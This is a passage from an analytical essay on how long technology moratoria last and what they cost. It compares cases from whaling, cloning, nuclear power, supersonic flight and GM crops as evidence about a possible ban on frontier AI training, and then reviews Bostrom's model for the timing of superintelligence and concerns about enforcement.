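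The permit halt was also weaker than it looked. The Houston Chronicle reviewed 14 projects and found that construction had continued at at least six of them, according to Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. Some developers used older permits that the regulator had not suspended, and others had no active permit. In October the regulator shut down its automated filing system after campaigners noticed that some permits were still getting through. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* relays a report that developers are now rushing to get permits before Hinojosa takes office in January. If she keeps her promise of a new halt, it will begin about two months after the first one ended.

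### What made an early end possible

| Halt | Who could end it | Condition for ending it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, most experiments | Scientists, by agreement | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | 7 months |
| Gain-of-function funding | US government | A new funding policy | 3 years and 2 months |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data protection regulator | Changes by OpenAI | 4 weeks |
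| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | None in the order; later a fix and promises by Anthropic | 18 days |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Its own security standards | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's frontier training | OpenAI | Its own security standards | 11 days |
| Anthropic's pretraining | Anthropic | Its own view of its progress | At least 6 weeks, still in force |
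| Texas environmental permits | Governor | An audit of data centres | 8 weeks |
| Texas power connections | Governor and regulators | An audit of data centres | Since 3 August, with no sign of an end |

The stated length of a halt was a poor guide to how long it lasted. The flu researchers' pause was meant to last 60 days but went on for a year, and the order against Anthropic had no end date but lasted 18 days.

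It seems to have mattered more whether the people under the restriction could act to end it. OpenAI in Italy and Anthropic in Washington could change their products within weeks. Virologists, who could not write the government's funding policy themselves, waited more than three years. But a restriction can remain in place if a company refuses to meet the conditions for lifting it. In January 2025 the Italian regulator issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. That order was still in force months later.

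The Sanders–Casar moratorium looks more like the gain-of-function pause, because developers could do little to get the new federal department ready sooner. They could probably do even less if Congress or the White House delayed appointments or funding.

Having a single decision-maker helped in Texas, where the governor ended the permit halt with a letter, though developers could not complete the audit themselves. It was not necessary at Asilomar, where about 140 people had to reach a rough consensus and most of the work still resumed within seven months of Berg's letter. Nor was it enough to end the US gain-of-function pause quickly, because the executive branch could have lifted the pause at any time without Congress but chose to wait for its advisers. A single decision-maker can also reimpose a restriction just as easily, as Trump did with gain-of-function funding.

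Most of these halts were narrow, which may have helped to end them by letting related research continue. Biologists could carry on with most of their experiments in 1974, so they kept learning about the techniques they feared. But narrow halts did not always end quickly. The gain-of-function pause covered only three kinds of virus and lasted the longest, perhaps partly because it stopped only 21 projects and few people outside virology had reason to complain. The Texas permit halt was broader, covering data centres across the state, but it was over in eight weeks.

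The effect of powerful users is harder to assess, because most of the recent cases involved them. Recombinant DNA is the clearest case without them. In 1974 the technique had no products or customers, and Genentech, which would later use it to make insulin, did not yet exist. The halt still ended quickly, because the people who wanted to use the technique also decided whether to resume. AI developers would not have that power under a statutory ban on frontier training. They would have to persuade Congress, with few customers to help them, because companies that relied on existing models could keep using them.

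Except in the case of the Texas permits, new rules or commitments replaced each government halt that ended. This is a good result for people who want AI development to continue under supervision, but for those worried about de facto bans, how officials apply the new rules matters more than when a halt ends.

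## Bans that outlasted their first reasons

Other restrictions on technologies have lasted for decades, and several are still in force. A ban persists through inertia if the people who could lift it would not adopt it today if it didn't already exist. Its age alone does not show this, and votes, polls and failed repeals usually provide only partial evidence.

### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The clause required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits" (reproduced in California Coastal Commission, 2010). It had no expiry date, so the limits would stay at zero unless the members agreed on new ones.

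The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the vote. Scientists were too uncertain about whale numbers for members to agree on safe catches, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The commission's scientists largely dealt with the first problem by designing a procedure that sets cautious catch limits from limited data. In 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* reported that a compromise might lead to the end of the moratorium the following April. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to allow a commercial catch. Philip Hammond, chair of the scientific committee, had resigned the year before in protest at the delay.

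The moratorium on commercial whaling passed in 1982 with 78 percent of the votes cast, just above the three quarters needed to change catch limits. It would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it. Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* that members voted 33 to 32 in 2006 for a declaration that the ban was "no longer necessary". That was far short of the majority needed to lift it. In 2018 members rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese package that would have reopened commercial whaling. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, the package included a proposal to let a simple majority change quotas (*2018*, 2018).

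Those 41 votes were 60 percent of the total. If they fairly reflect opinion on the moratorium, its supporters have easily enough votes to keep it but too few to adopt it today. To that extent, it survives because it is already in place. But the voting rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the moratorium would have survived the 2018 vote even if a simple majority had been enough to lift it.

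The latest attempt to reopen commercial whaling failed this autumn. Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that a resolution proposed by Antigua and Barbuda with Palau, St Kitts and Nevis and others was withdrawn on the last day of the commission's meeting in Hobart, Australia. At the same meeting, a plan for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority, as Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reports. Lifting the moratorium would require the same majority.

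Many of those supporters no longer rely on whale numbers. Britain's oceans minister calls commercial whaling "unnecessarily cruel" in Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, an objection that applies however many whales there are. OceanCare's *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* reports a 2026 poll from Antigua and Barbuda, whose government supports commercial whaling. In the poll, 64 percent of people opposed the practice, and 68 percent had not known their government's position. Conservationists commissioned the poll, but it suggests that votes to lift the ban can misrepresent public opinion as easily as votes to keep it.

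People who think killing whales is wrong would say the whaling ban began with a weak reason and now has a strong one. Whalers would say they agreed to rules for managing a catch and the other members changed the purpose. Both descriptions seem fair. A moratorium on frontier AI training could also outlast its original reason if people who first wanted time for safety research came to object to superintelligence itself.

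Countries that strongly opposed the whaling moratorium have avoided being bound by it. Norway hunts under a formal objection, Iceland hunts under a reservation, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. Japan's departure removed a vote for lifting the moratorium, which made the ban harder to repeal but left it covering less whaling. Iceland's government now plans a bill for next spring that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters, according to Rhein-Zeitung. Icelandic whalers had resumed hunting in June after two years without a hunt. *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) attributes the pause partly to weak demand.

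### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Bans on cloning people have lasted too, but the original reasons for them still largely hold. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly the sheep, the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts. Governments began to prohibit human reproductive cloning within months, because they feared for the health of cloned children and thought cloning people was an affront to human dignity. The health risk has since fallen but remains. When a Chinese team cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, it transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy infants.

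Public opinion has hardly changed either. In every Gallup poll on the question since 2001, fewer than a fifth of Americans have called cloning humans morally acceptable. Demand is also low, since most people who want children have other ways to have them. A legislature without a ban on reproductive cloning would probably pass one today, so the survival of existing bans is poor evidence for Premise 1.

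Whether to ban gene editing that children would inherit is a harder question, because it might one day prevent serious diseases. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. The biophysicist He Jiankui had already done this in China, announcing the birth of twins in November 2018, and went to prison for it.

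The American restriction is only a clause in the yearly budget. Since December 2015 it has stopped the FDA from considering any trial that would create a gene-edited baby. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, so opponents regularly get a chance to end it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee put it back within weeks, so legislators had noticed the ban and chosen to keep it. Keeping it took little political effort, though, because the clause is part of a large budget bill that Congress has to pass anyway.

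A government can make an exception to a ban without giving up the ban, as Britain did in 2015, when Parliament allowed doctors to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, with a donor's. The change is heritable, and British law otherwise forbids heritable changes. Parliament had written a power to permit this treatment into the law in 2008, and families affected by mitochondrial disease campaigned for it. Like the AIDS patients who protested against the FDA, they wanted a specific treatment. Researchers reported the first eight births in 2025.

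### California's condition

In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. Governor Jerry Brown signed the law days before a referendum on a stricter measure, which voters rejected by about two to one. The state could not meet this condition itself, because only the federal government could approve a disposal method, and it had no duty to do so quickly for California.

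In 1982 Congress promised to start taking spent fuel from power stations by 1998. In 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, and in 2002 it approved the site over Nevada's objections. The Obama administration moved to abandon the project in 2010, and funding stopped soon afterwards. The country still has no permanent repository for this fuel, so California's condition has gone unmet for 50 years, mainly because of the dispute over the Nevada site.

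It is less clear whether the reason behind the condition still holds. Federal law reserves nuclear safety to the federal government, so California defended its ban on economic grounds. It argued that without somewhere to send the waste, a plant's storage pools might fill up and force it to close early, leaving customers with the bill. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1983. Since then, operators have moved older fuel into dry casks, which are concrete-shielded steel containers beside the reactors, and have kept their plants running without a repository. The casks have resolved most of the economic concern, but they do not meet the condition, which requires permanent disposal. People who think it wrong to leave dangerous waste to later generations would still consider the condition justified.

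For a long time, Californians also wanted fewer reactors. In 1989 Sacramento voters closed a working reactor. In 2022, with power short and climate targets to meet, the legislature voted by large majorities to let the state's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, run five years longer than planned. It could do this without changing the 1976 ban, which covers only new plants. A bill to exempt small reactors from the ban did not pass in 2023.

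The ban may also have made little difference to the state for much of its history. No American utility ordered a new reactor for about three decades after 1978, even where the law allowed it. When nobody is trying to do what a ban prohibits, it can stay in force without strong feelings on either side.

### Nuclear bans that governments have repealed

Several governments have ended restrictions of this kind:

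| Place | Restriction adopted | Repealed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 1983 | 2016 | 33 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | 2017 | 33 |
| Montana | 1978 | 2021 | 43 |
| West Virginia | 1996 | 2022 | 26 |
| Illinois | 1987 | 2023 for small reactors, 2026 for all | 36 and 39 |
| Belgium | 2003 | 2025 | 22 |

Wisconsin, Kentucky, West Virginia and Illinois, much like California, barred new reactors until the waste problem was solved. Each of the four legislatures removed that condition while the problem was still unsolved, because it now wanted the reactors more. Kentucky, West Virginia and Montana were losing coal plants and wanted to replace them. In Illinois, which already gets about half its electricity from reactors, legislators worried about climate targets and later about rising demand from data centres. Governor J. B. Pritzker vetoed a first repeal in August 2023, signed a narrower one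 for reactors of up to 300 megawatts that December, and ended the rest of the ban in January 2026.

Belgium's 2003 nuclear phase-out law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation. Parliament amended it several times to keep particular reactors running. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up gas prices, the government decided to extend the operation of the two newest reactors by ten years. A new coalition then took office, and in May 2025 Parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions.

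Such a lopsided vote suggests that the ban had lost support some time before. The vote had little immediate effect on the reactors. Two more closed that autumn because their owner had spent years preparing to shut them. Wisconsin lifted its ban ten years ago and still has no new reactor. All six places took a long time to reverse their bans in law, and reversing the effects in practice has taken longer.

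These bans seem to have ended more because of outside shocks or new needs than because anyone found that the original danger had passed. This is mildly reassuring about whether an AI ban could be reversed, since demand for more capable systems would probably grow during the ban. But it gives less reason to hope that the ban would end because the systems had become safe.

### Germany's three months

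Germany is Barnett's main example of a temporary halt that became permanent. Parliament had already agreed in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, though, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in autumn 2010, by an average of 12 years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. The seven oldest reactors had to shut down, and an eighth was already offline.

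The government then asked two panels for advice. The reactor safety commission found that German plants were fairly robust. An ethics commission recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade, because a serious accident could never be ruled out and other sources of energy were available. Meanwhile, the Greens had won the state of Baden-Württemberg from Merkel's party. On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors shut and to close the other nine by the end of 2022.

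This was a deliberate and popular decision. The three-month order expired on schedule in mid-June, and if the Bundestag had done nothing, operators could have gone back to the longer reactor lifetimes they had gained the year before. The halt may still have mattered, because the country was already managing without eight reactors when legislators voted, and nobody had to order them off. But Fukushima and the state election are enough to explain the result, and it is impossible to separate their effects from the halt's with only one case.

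Inertia is easier to see at the end of Germany's nuclear phase-out. In April 2023, when the last three reactors closed, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the exit was wrong and 34 percent thought it was right. The government had already kept the reactors running for three and a half months past the deadline because of the gas shortage. The Greens, then in the coalition, would not accept a longer extension, and the operators had not ordered new fuel or planned to keep the staff. In January 2026, when dismantling was well advanced, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake.

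The phase-out kept its majority for years and then lost it when there was little left to save. Barnett is right that a short halt can be the first step to a long one. But Germany had to pass a law to continue its halt, so the case does not show that halts continue by default.

### A speed limit in place of a noise limit

Since 1973, US rules have barred civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land without special permission. An aircraft at that speed trails a cone of compressed air, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom when it passes over them.

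The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested sonic booms over Oklahoma City in 1964. For six months residents heard eight a day, starting at seven in the morning. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, the agency logged more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 claims for damage. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91 to 73 percent over the trial. A physicist, William Shurcliff, founded a citizens' league against the boom in 1967, Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the ban followed in 1973.

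The FAA banned supersonic flight over land in 1973 to prevent sonic booms. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency's proposal to repeal the ban, explains that the FAA could not monitor or control booms well at the time, and that researchers could not identify a level people would accept. Forbidding the speed was a simple way to prevent the noise. Even then, the agency expected that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it offered permits for test flights partly so that someone could prove this was possible.

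About 50 years passed before the rule reflected that idea. The FAA asked for information on supersonic engines and noise in 1986, proposed noise limits for take-off and landing in 1990, and withdrew them in 1994 to do more research. After Congress told it in 2018 to take a lead on supersonic rules, it proposed new take-off and landing limits in 2020, but turned to negotiating an international standard instead. None of these efforts would have lifted the ban on supersonic flight over land.

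President Trump ordered the repeal of the ban on supersonic flight over land in June 2025 and gave the FAA until 3 December, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline, and took comments until 17 August. Under the proposal, an airline could fly at any speed if the boom's pressure at the surface stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot. That is about an eighteenth of the pressure from an airliner like Concorde, based on Popular Science's figure. Pilots could meet the limit by flying at heights and speeds where the atmosphere bends the shock wave back up before it reaches the ground. The company Boom Supersonic did this in a test in February 2025.

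Even a final rule would not be enough to start supersonic passenger flights. The FAA does not expect any manufacturer to apply for approval of a new aircraft based on this rule alone, because there are still no limits on take-off and landing noise for supersonic aircraft. It planned to propose those later in the year, according to FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). NASA is also still collecting evidence with its X-59, which makes a soft thump instead of a boom and left California for Florida on 28 October. The News International's *NASA's X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida* reports that NASA will fly it over communities to see how people react. Popular Science criticizes the FAA for proposing to lift the ban before any such tests.

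The ban on supersonic flight still serves a purpose because people still dislike sonic booms, but its use of speed to measure noise has outlasted its reason. Inertia probably does not explain all 53 years, since the technique for keeping booms from reaching the ground became practical only recently, if it has. But the ban also gave manufacturers less reason to develop quiet aircraft, and after Concorde retired in 2003, no airline had a supersonic fleet and a reason to complain. High fuel costs would have kept the market small even without the ban.

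A limit on training computation could have the same problem. If researchers found a way to train large models safely, a company that used it would still exceed the limit, just as a silent supersonic aircraft would still break a speed limit.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

Between October 1998 and May 2004, the European Union had a de facto ban on new genetically modified crops and foods. It approved none under its main law on them, although nobody had passed a law to stop approvals.

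Approvals needed 62 of the 87 votes that member governments then held. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the products and tracing them through the food chain. These five countries had 30 votes, which left at most 57 in favour. Under the law, if ministers failed to decide within three months, the European Commission was supposed to approve the product itself. The Commission did not do so, and applications waited.

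The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The EU adopted its labelling and tracing rules that year, and the halt ended in May 2004 when the Commission approved a type of sweetcorn. The WTO panel reported more than two years later, in 2006. It found that the halt had unduly delayed the handling of applications, and that national bans in six countries were not based on proper risk assessments. It did not rule on whether the products were safe, or on whether Europe could require approval before sale.

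The halt therefore ended roughly as the five governments had said it would, once the new rules were in place. Unlike California's condition, theirs was one the EU itself could meet. Pressure from the trade complaint may also have helped, and the timing fits both explanations.

Governments remained about as divided afterwards as before, and hardly ever reached the required majority for or against a product. Earlier deadlocks had blocked approval, but the Commission now used its power to approve imports for food and animal feed.

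Since 2015 national governments have been able to opt out of cultivation of the crops for reasons other than safety, and 17 of the 28 EU members at the time did so for their whole territory. They had to send a request, so inertia plainly doesn't explain this part of Europe's resistance.

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that crops made with newer techniques such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's own genes without adding foreign ones, fall under the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms. Legislators had not considered CRISPR when they wrote that law, because it did not exist as an editing tool until 2012. The Commission proposed looser rules in July 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states settled a text in December 2025. The text exempts edited plants from most of the old requirements if they could also have come from conventional breeding, though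 their seeds need a label. Plants with larger changes and plants engineered to tolerate herbicides stay under the stricter law. The agreement came seven years after the ruling, although many European scientists had said from the start that the technique carried no special risk.

### What collections of cases can show

Barnett divided technology moratoria into those that governments lift quickly and those that become indefinite bans. He put the halts on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research in the first group, along with the FDA's partial halt on consumer genetic testing in 2013. In the second, he put the moratoria on human cloning and heritable gene editing, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests. He chose these few cases to illustrate a point, and some fit badly. The test moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed.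 The 1963 treaty against above-ground tests was a new agreement. Funding for gain-of-function research, which he placed in the first group, has stopped again since he wrote.

Larger collections exist, but they don't show how often bans outlast their reasons. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that somebody could have profited from but gave up because of harm to others or ethical objections. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related literature. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but a technology gets onto the list only if somebody resisted it, and a ban that ended promptly would probably never come up.

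Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out some of these studies, drew on about a dozen examples, including nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He concluded that ordinary institutions can stop progress in one field for around 50 years while the rest of society carries on. If he is right, a long ban on AI would not need the worldwide police state that Barnett feared. Heninger also thinks such bans take a concerted effort. He has little evidence about longer periods, and he accepts that AI differs from most of his examples because software is so easy to copy.

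The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled a longer list, mostly of technologies that governments delayed or abandoned. It includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons nobody built leave few traces. But he counts projects that governments dropped because of cost, infighting or doubts that they would work. Some of his explanations are also open to question. A reader objected that electric cars lost out a century ago because of their batteries, not because drivers thought petrol cars were more masculine, as Maas had suggested. Maas presented the list as work in progress, and as a reason to think that restraint is possible, not that it is wise.

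Neither list records when the reason for a ban lapsed or how long the ban lasted after that. To estimate the risk in Premise 1, a researcher would have to follow every ban adopted in some period, including the forgotten ones. The American state restrictions on new reactors come closest to such a sample. About 16 states adopted one, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, and by January 2026 at least five had repealed theirs completely, the quickest after 26 years. This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because the states copied one another, so the cases are hardly independent, and for most of the period no utility wanted to build a reactor. A legislature that lifted its ban in 1990 would probably have gained nothing, and few people had any reason to ask for repeal.

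## What a lasting ban costs

State bans on new reactors probably did Americans little harm while no utility wanted to build one. Germany and Japan shut down reactors that were already running, so they had to get the electricity from other sources. Economists have estimated the cost of these shutdowns, and their estimates are some of the best evidence for premise 2, that a ban does harm while it lasts.

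### Germany's coal and Japan's winters

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and power-plant output, then used it to estimate what each plant would have produced in each hour if the reactors had stayed open. This let them separate the effect of the closures from the effects of new wind and solar farms and falling coal prices. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity.

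Most of the harm from Germany's nuclear phase-out came from extra air pollution. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) attributed about 1,100 additional deaths a year to local pollution and valued each life at $7.9 million, for a total of $8.7 billion a year. Carbon dioxide and more expensive electricity brought the cost to about $12 billion a year. The benefits, mainly a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store, came to under $200 million.

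The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), puts the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from pollution deaths. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains that the data run to 2019 and that the result holds even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. On these figures, and leaving waste aside, the phase-out would pay for itself only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had an accident every 25 to 67 years costing €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima.

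The number of deaths is uncertain because nobody can identify the people who died. Researchers estimate how much pollution rose around each plant and apply other studies' findings on how deadly such pollution is. Estimates of the total therefore vary widely. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 deaths, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a report by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 24,000.

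The cost also depends on what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors open. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* reports that new renewable power more than filled the gap the reactors left. The closures did harm because that renewable power could have replaced coal instead. With both nuclear and renewable power, Germany would have burned a third less coal for electricity. Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at Berkeley, told Grist that the study focused too narrowly on a fairly obvious question. If voters accepted the rapid growth of renewables partly because it replaced nuclear power, the cost was smaller.

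In Japan, the harm came from higher electricity prices. All the country's reactors stopped after the Fukushima accident, and more expensive imported fossil fuels replaced them. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people used less electricity in response, and that more of them died in very cold weather. In a Cato Institute brief on this research, they compared these deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Extrapolated to the whole country, deaths from higher prices would probably have exceeded the combined total within four years, which implies at least 340 a year.

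In the abstract of the version they published in 2021, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi left out the comparison with the accident and claimed only that higher prices caused more deaths in cold weather. Even if the comparison is right, it does not show that the shutdown was a mistake, because the shutdown was meant to prevent a second accident and nobody knows how many people that would have killed. The government could also have subsidised heating while keeping the reactors shut.

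### Golden Rice and the question of when a technology is ready

German and Japanese reactors were already working, so economists knew what the countries had given up. When a technology has never been used, the loss from delay depends on when it would have been ready.

Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life in a decade because the rice was delayed. A five-year-old who would have lived to 70 loses 65 years, so this is equivalent to the deaths of about 22,000 such children.

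Wesseler and Zilberman blamed the delay in approving the rice on opposition to the crop, but they did not measure that opposition's influence directly. They reasoned that a government would approve the rice once the benefits outweighed the costs it perceived. Those perceived costs had to be at least $199 million a year to explain the delay, according to the abstract quoted in Reason.

Critics doubt that the rice was ready, though David Ropeik wrote in Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* that only the approval process stood in its way. The first version, from 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and a version with about 20 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it with varieties that farmers wanted to grow. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading candidate yielded less than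 local varieties in field trials. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued that such problems explained the delay better than activism did.

In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered their critics and still concluded that misguided regulations had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. They and their critics could both be partly right, since strict rules on field trials also slow breeding. Regulation did become the main obstacle later, at least in the Philippines, which approved the rice for cultivation in 2021. An appeals court revoked the permit in 2024. Still, an estimate of the life years lost since 2021 would be far smaller than an estimate of those lost since 2002.

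The uncertainty is much greater for frontier AI. Nobody knows when more capable models would produce a given cure, or how much of the work existing models could do during a ban.

### What delay could cost people alive today

The greatest harm that opponents attribute to a ban on frontier AI training is a delay in curing disease and ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom weighed this delay against the risk of extinction, considering only the interests of people already alive.

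He began with a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposed, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

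(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it raised it to only 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. If developers launch superintelligence after t years, a person alive today can expect to live for:

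E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time she lives during the wait. The second is her chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of catastrophe at the start, and r is the rate at which it falls. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research improves her chances by more than a year of ordinary risks reduces them. The formula gives these best waiting times:

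| Risk of catastrophe at the start | Risk falls by 1 percent of its level each year | Falls by 10 percent | Falls by 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20 percent | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Suppose, in the same formula, that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Launching immediately gives an expected 700 years of life, and waiting nine years gives about 910. If the pause overran to 50 years, the figure would be only about 430, because most people alive today would die before the launch. Any halt longer than about 28 years would be worse for them than no halt. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the limit would be about 16 months. On these assumptions, someone could sensibly support a short pause and oppose one that was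 likely to last.

In Bostrom's more realistic versions of the model, people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better as well as longer. People who would refuse a coin toss between dying and doubling their remaining years should also wait longer. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, so a pause of months or a few years at that point is usually worthwhile. A ban on frontier training would stop developers earlier, when he thinks a pause achieves less.

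Bostrom listed more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including turning into a permanent ban. People might postpone the launch each time the date arrived, or the officials in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, and so prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks a permanent halt is least likely when a leading company pauses by using up some of its lead, because the pause ends when rivals catch up. He sees more risk in a government moratorium, especially if it comes from a popular movement that stigmatises superintelligence, and still more in a tightly enforced worldwide ban.

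### Objections to Bostrom's model

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as a case for speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow viewpoint all things considered, but that it could form part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

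Leaving out future generations probably makes the biggest difference. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely, because so many people might live later. He writes in his online introduction to the paper that he had planned to cover that perspective too, but left it out to limit the length.

The death rate in the timing formula also makes short waits look more harmful than they are. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. Most people are young enough to survive a ten-year wait. With 0.75 percent in the formula, the best wait for a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer would be a little lower, because the death rate rises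 as today's population ages. A ban that lasted many decades would still deprive most people now alive of their chance of a much longer life, if superintelligence could provide one.

Medicine would also keep advancing during a ban. Bostrom notes that a long delay would do much less harm if an effective treatment for ageing came from another source.

### Would enforcement require a surveillance state?

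Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose worried that a long ban on frontier AI training would damage political freedom. Their argument has four steps:

1. Training a model of a given capability keeps getting cheaper.
2. Governments therefore have to police smaller and smaller groups.
3. This takes more and more surveillance.
4. The surveillance, or the harm it does to institutions, outlasts the ban.

Barnett thought that human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ operations to train, which cost about $1 million in 2023. He calculated that even if a ban on hardware made chips roughly ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade.

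Training has become much cheaper. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calculated that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in early 2026, a fall of about 60 percent a year. At that rate, training costs would fall a thousandfold in seven and a half years.

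These rates come from years when thousands of people worked freely on better methods and could buy better chips. Supporters of a ban want to restrict both. Chips are easier to restrict because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. A few governments could therefore stop most new production, and chips already sold would gradually wear out. Better methods are much harder to stop because they spread as papers and code. Barnett pointed out that stopping them would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech.

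The second step depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, first sold in 2022, about a month, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. If the computation needed kept halving every eight months, then within seven years ten such chips could train an equally capable model in about a month. But if only models far beyond today's are dangerous, governments could ignore small groups for longer.

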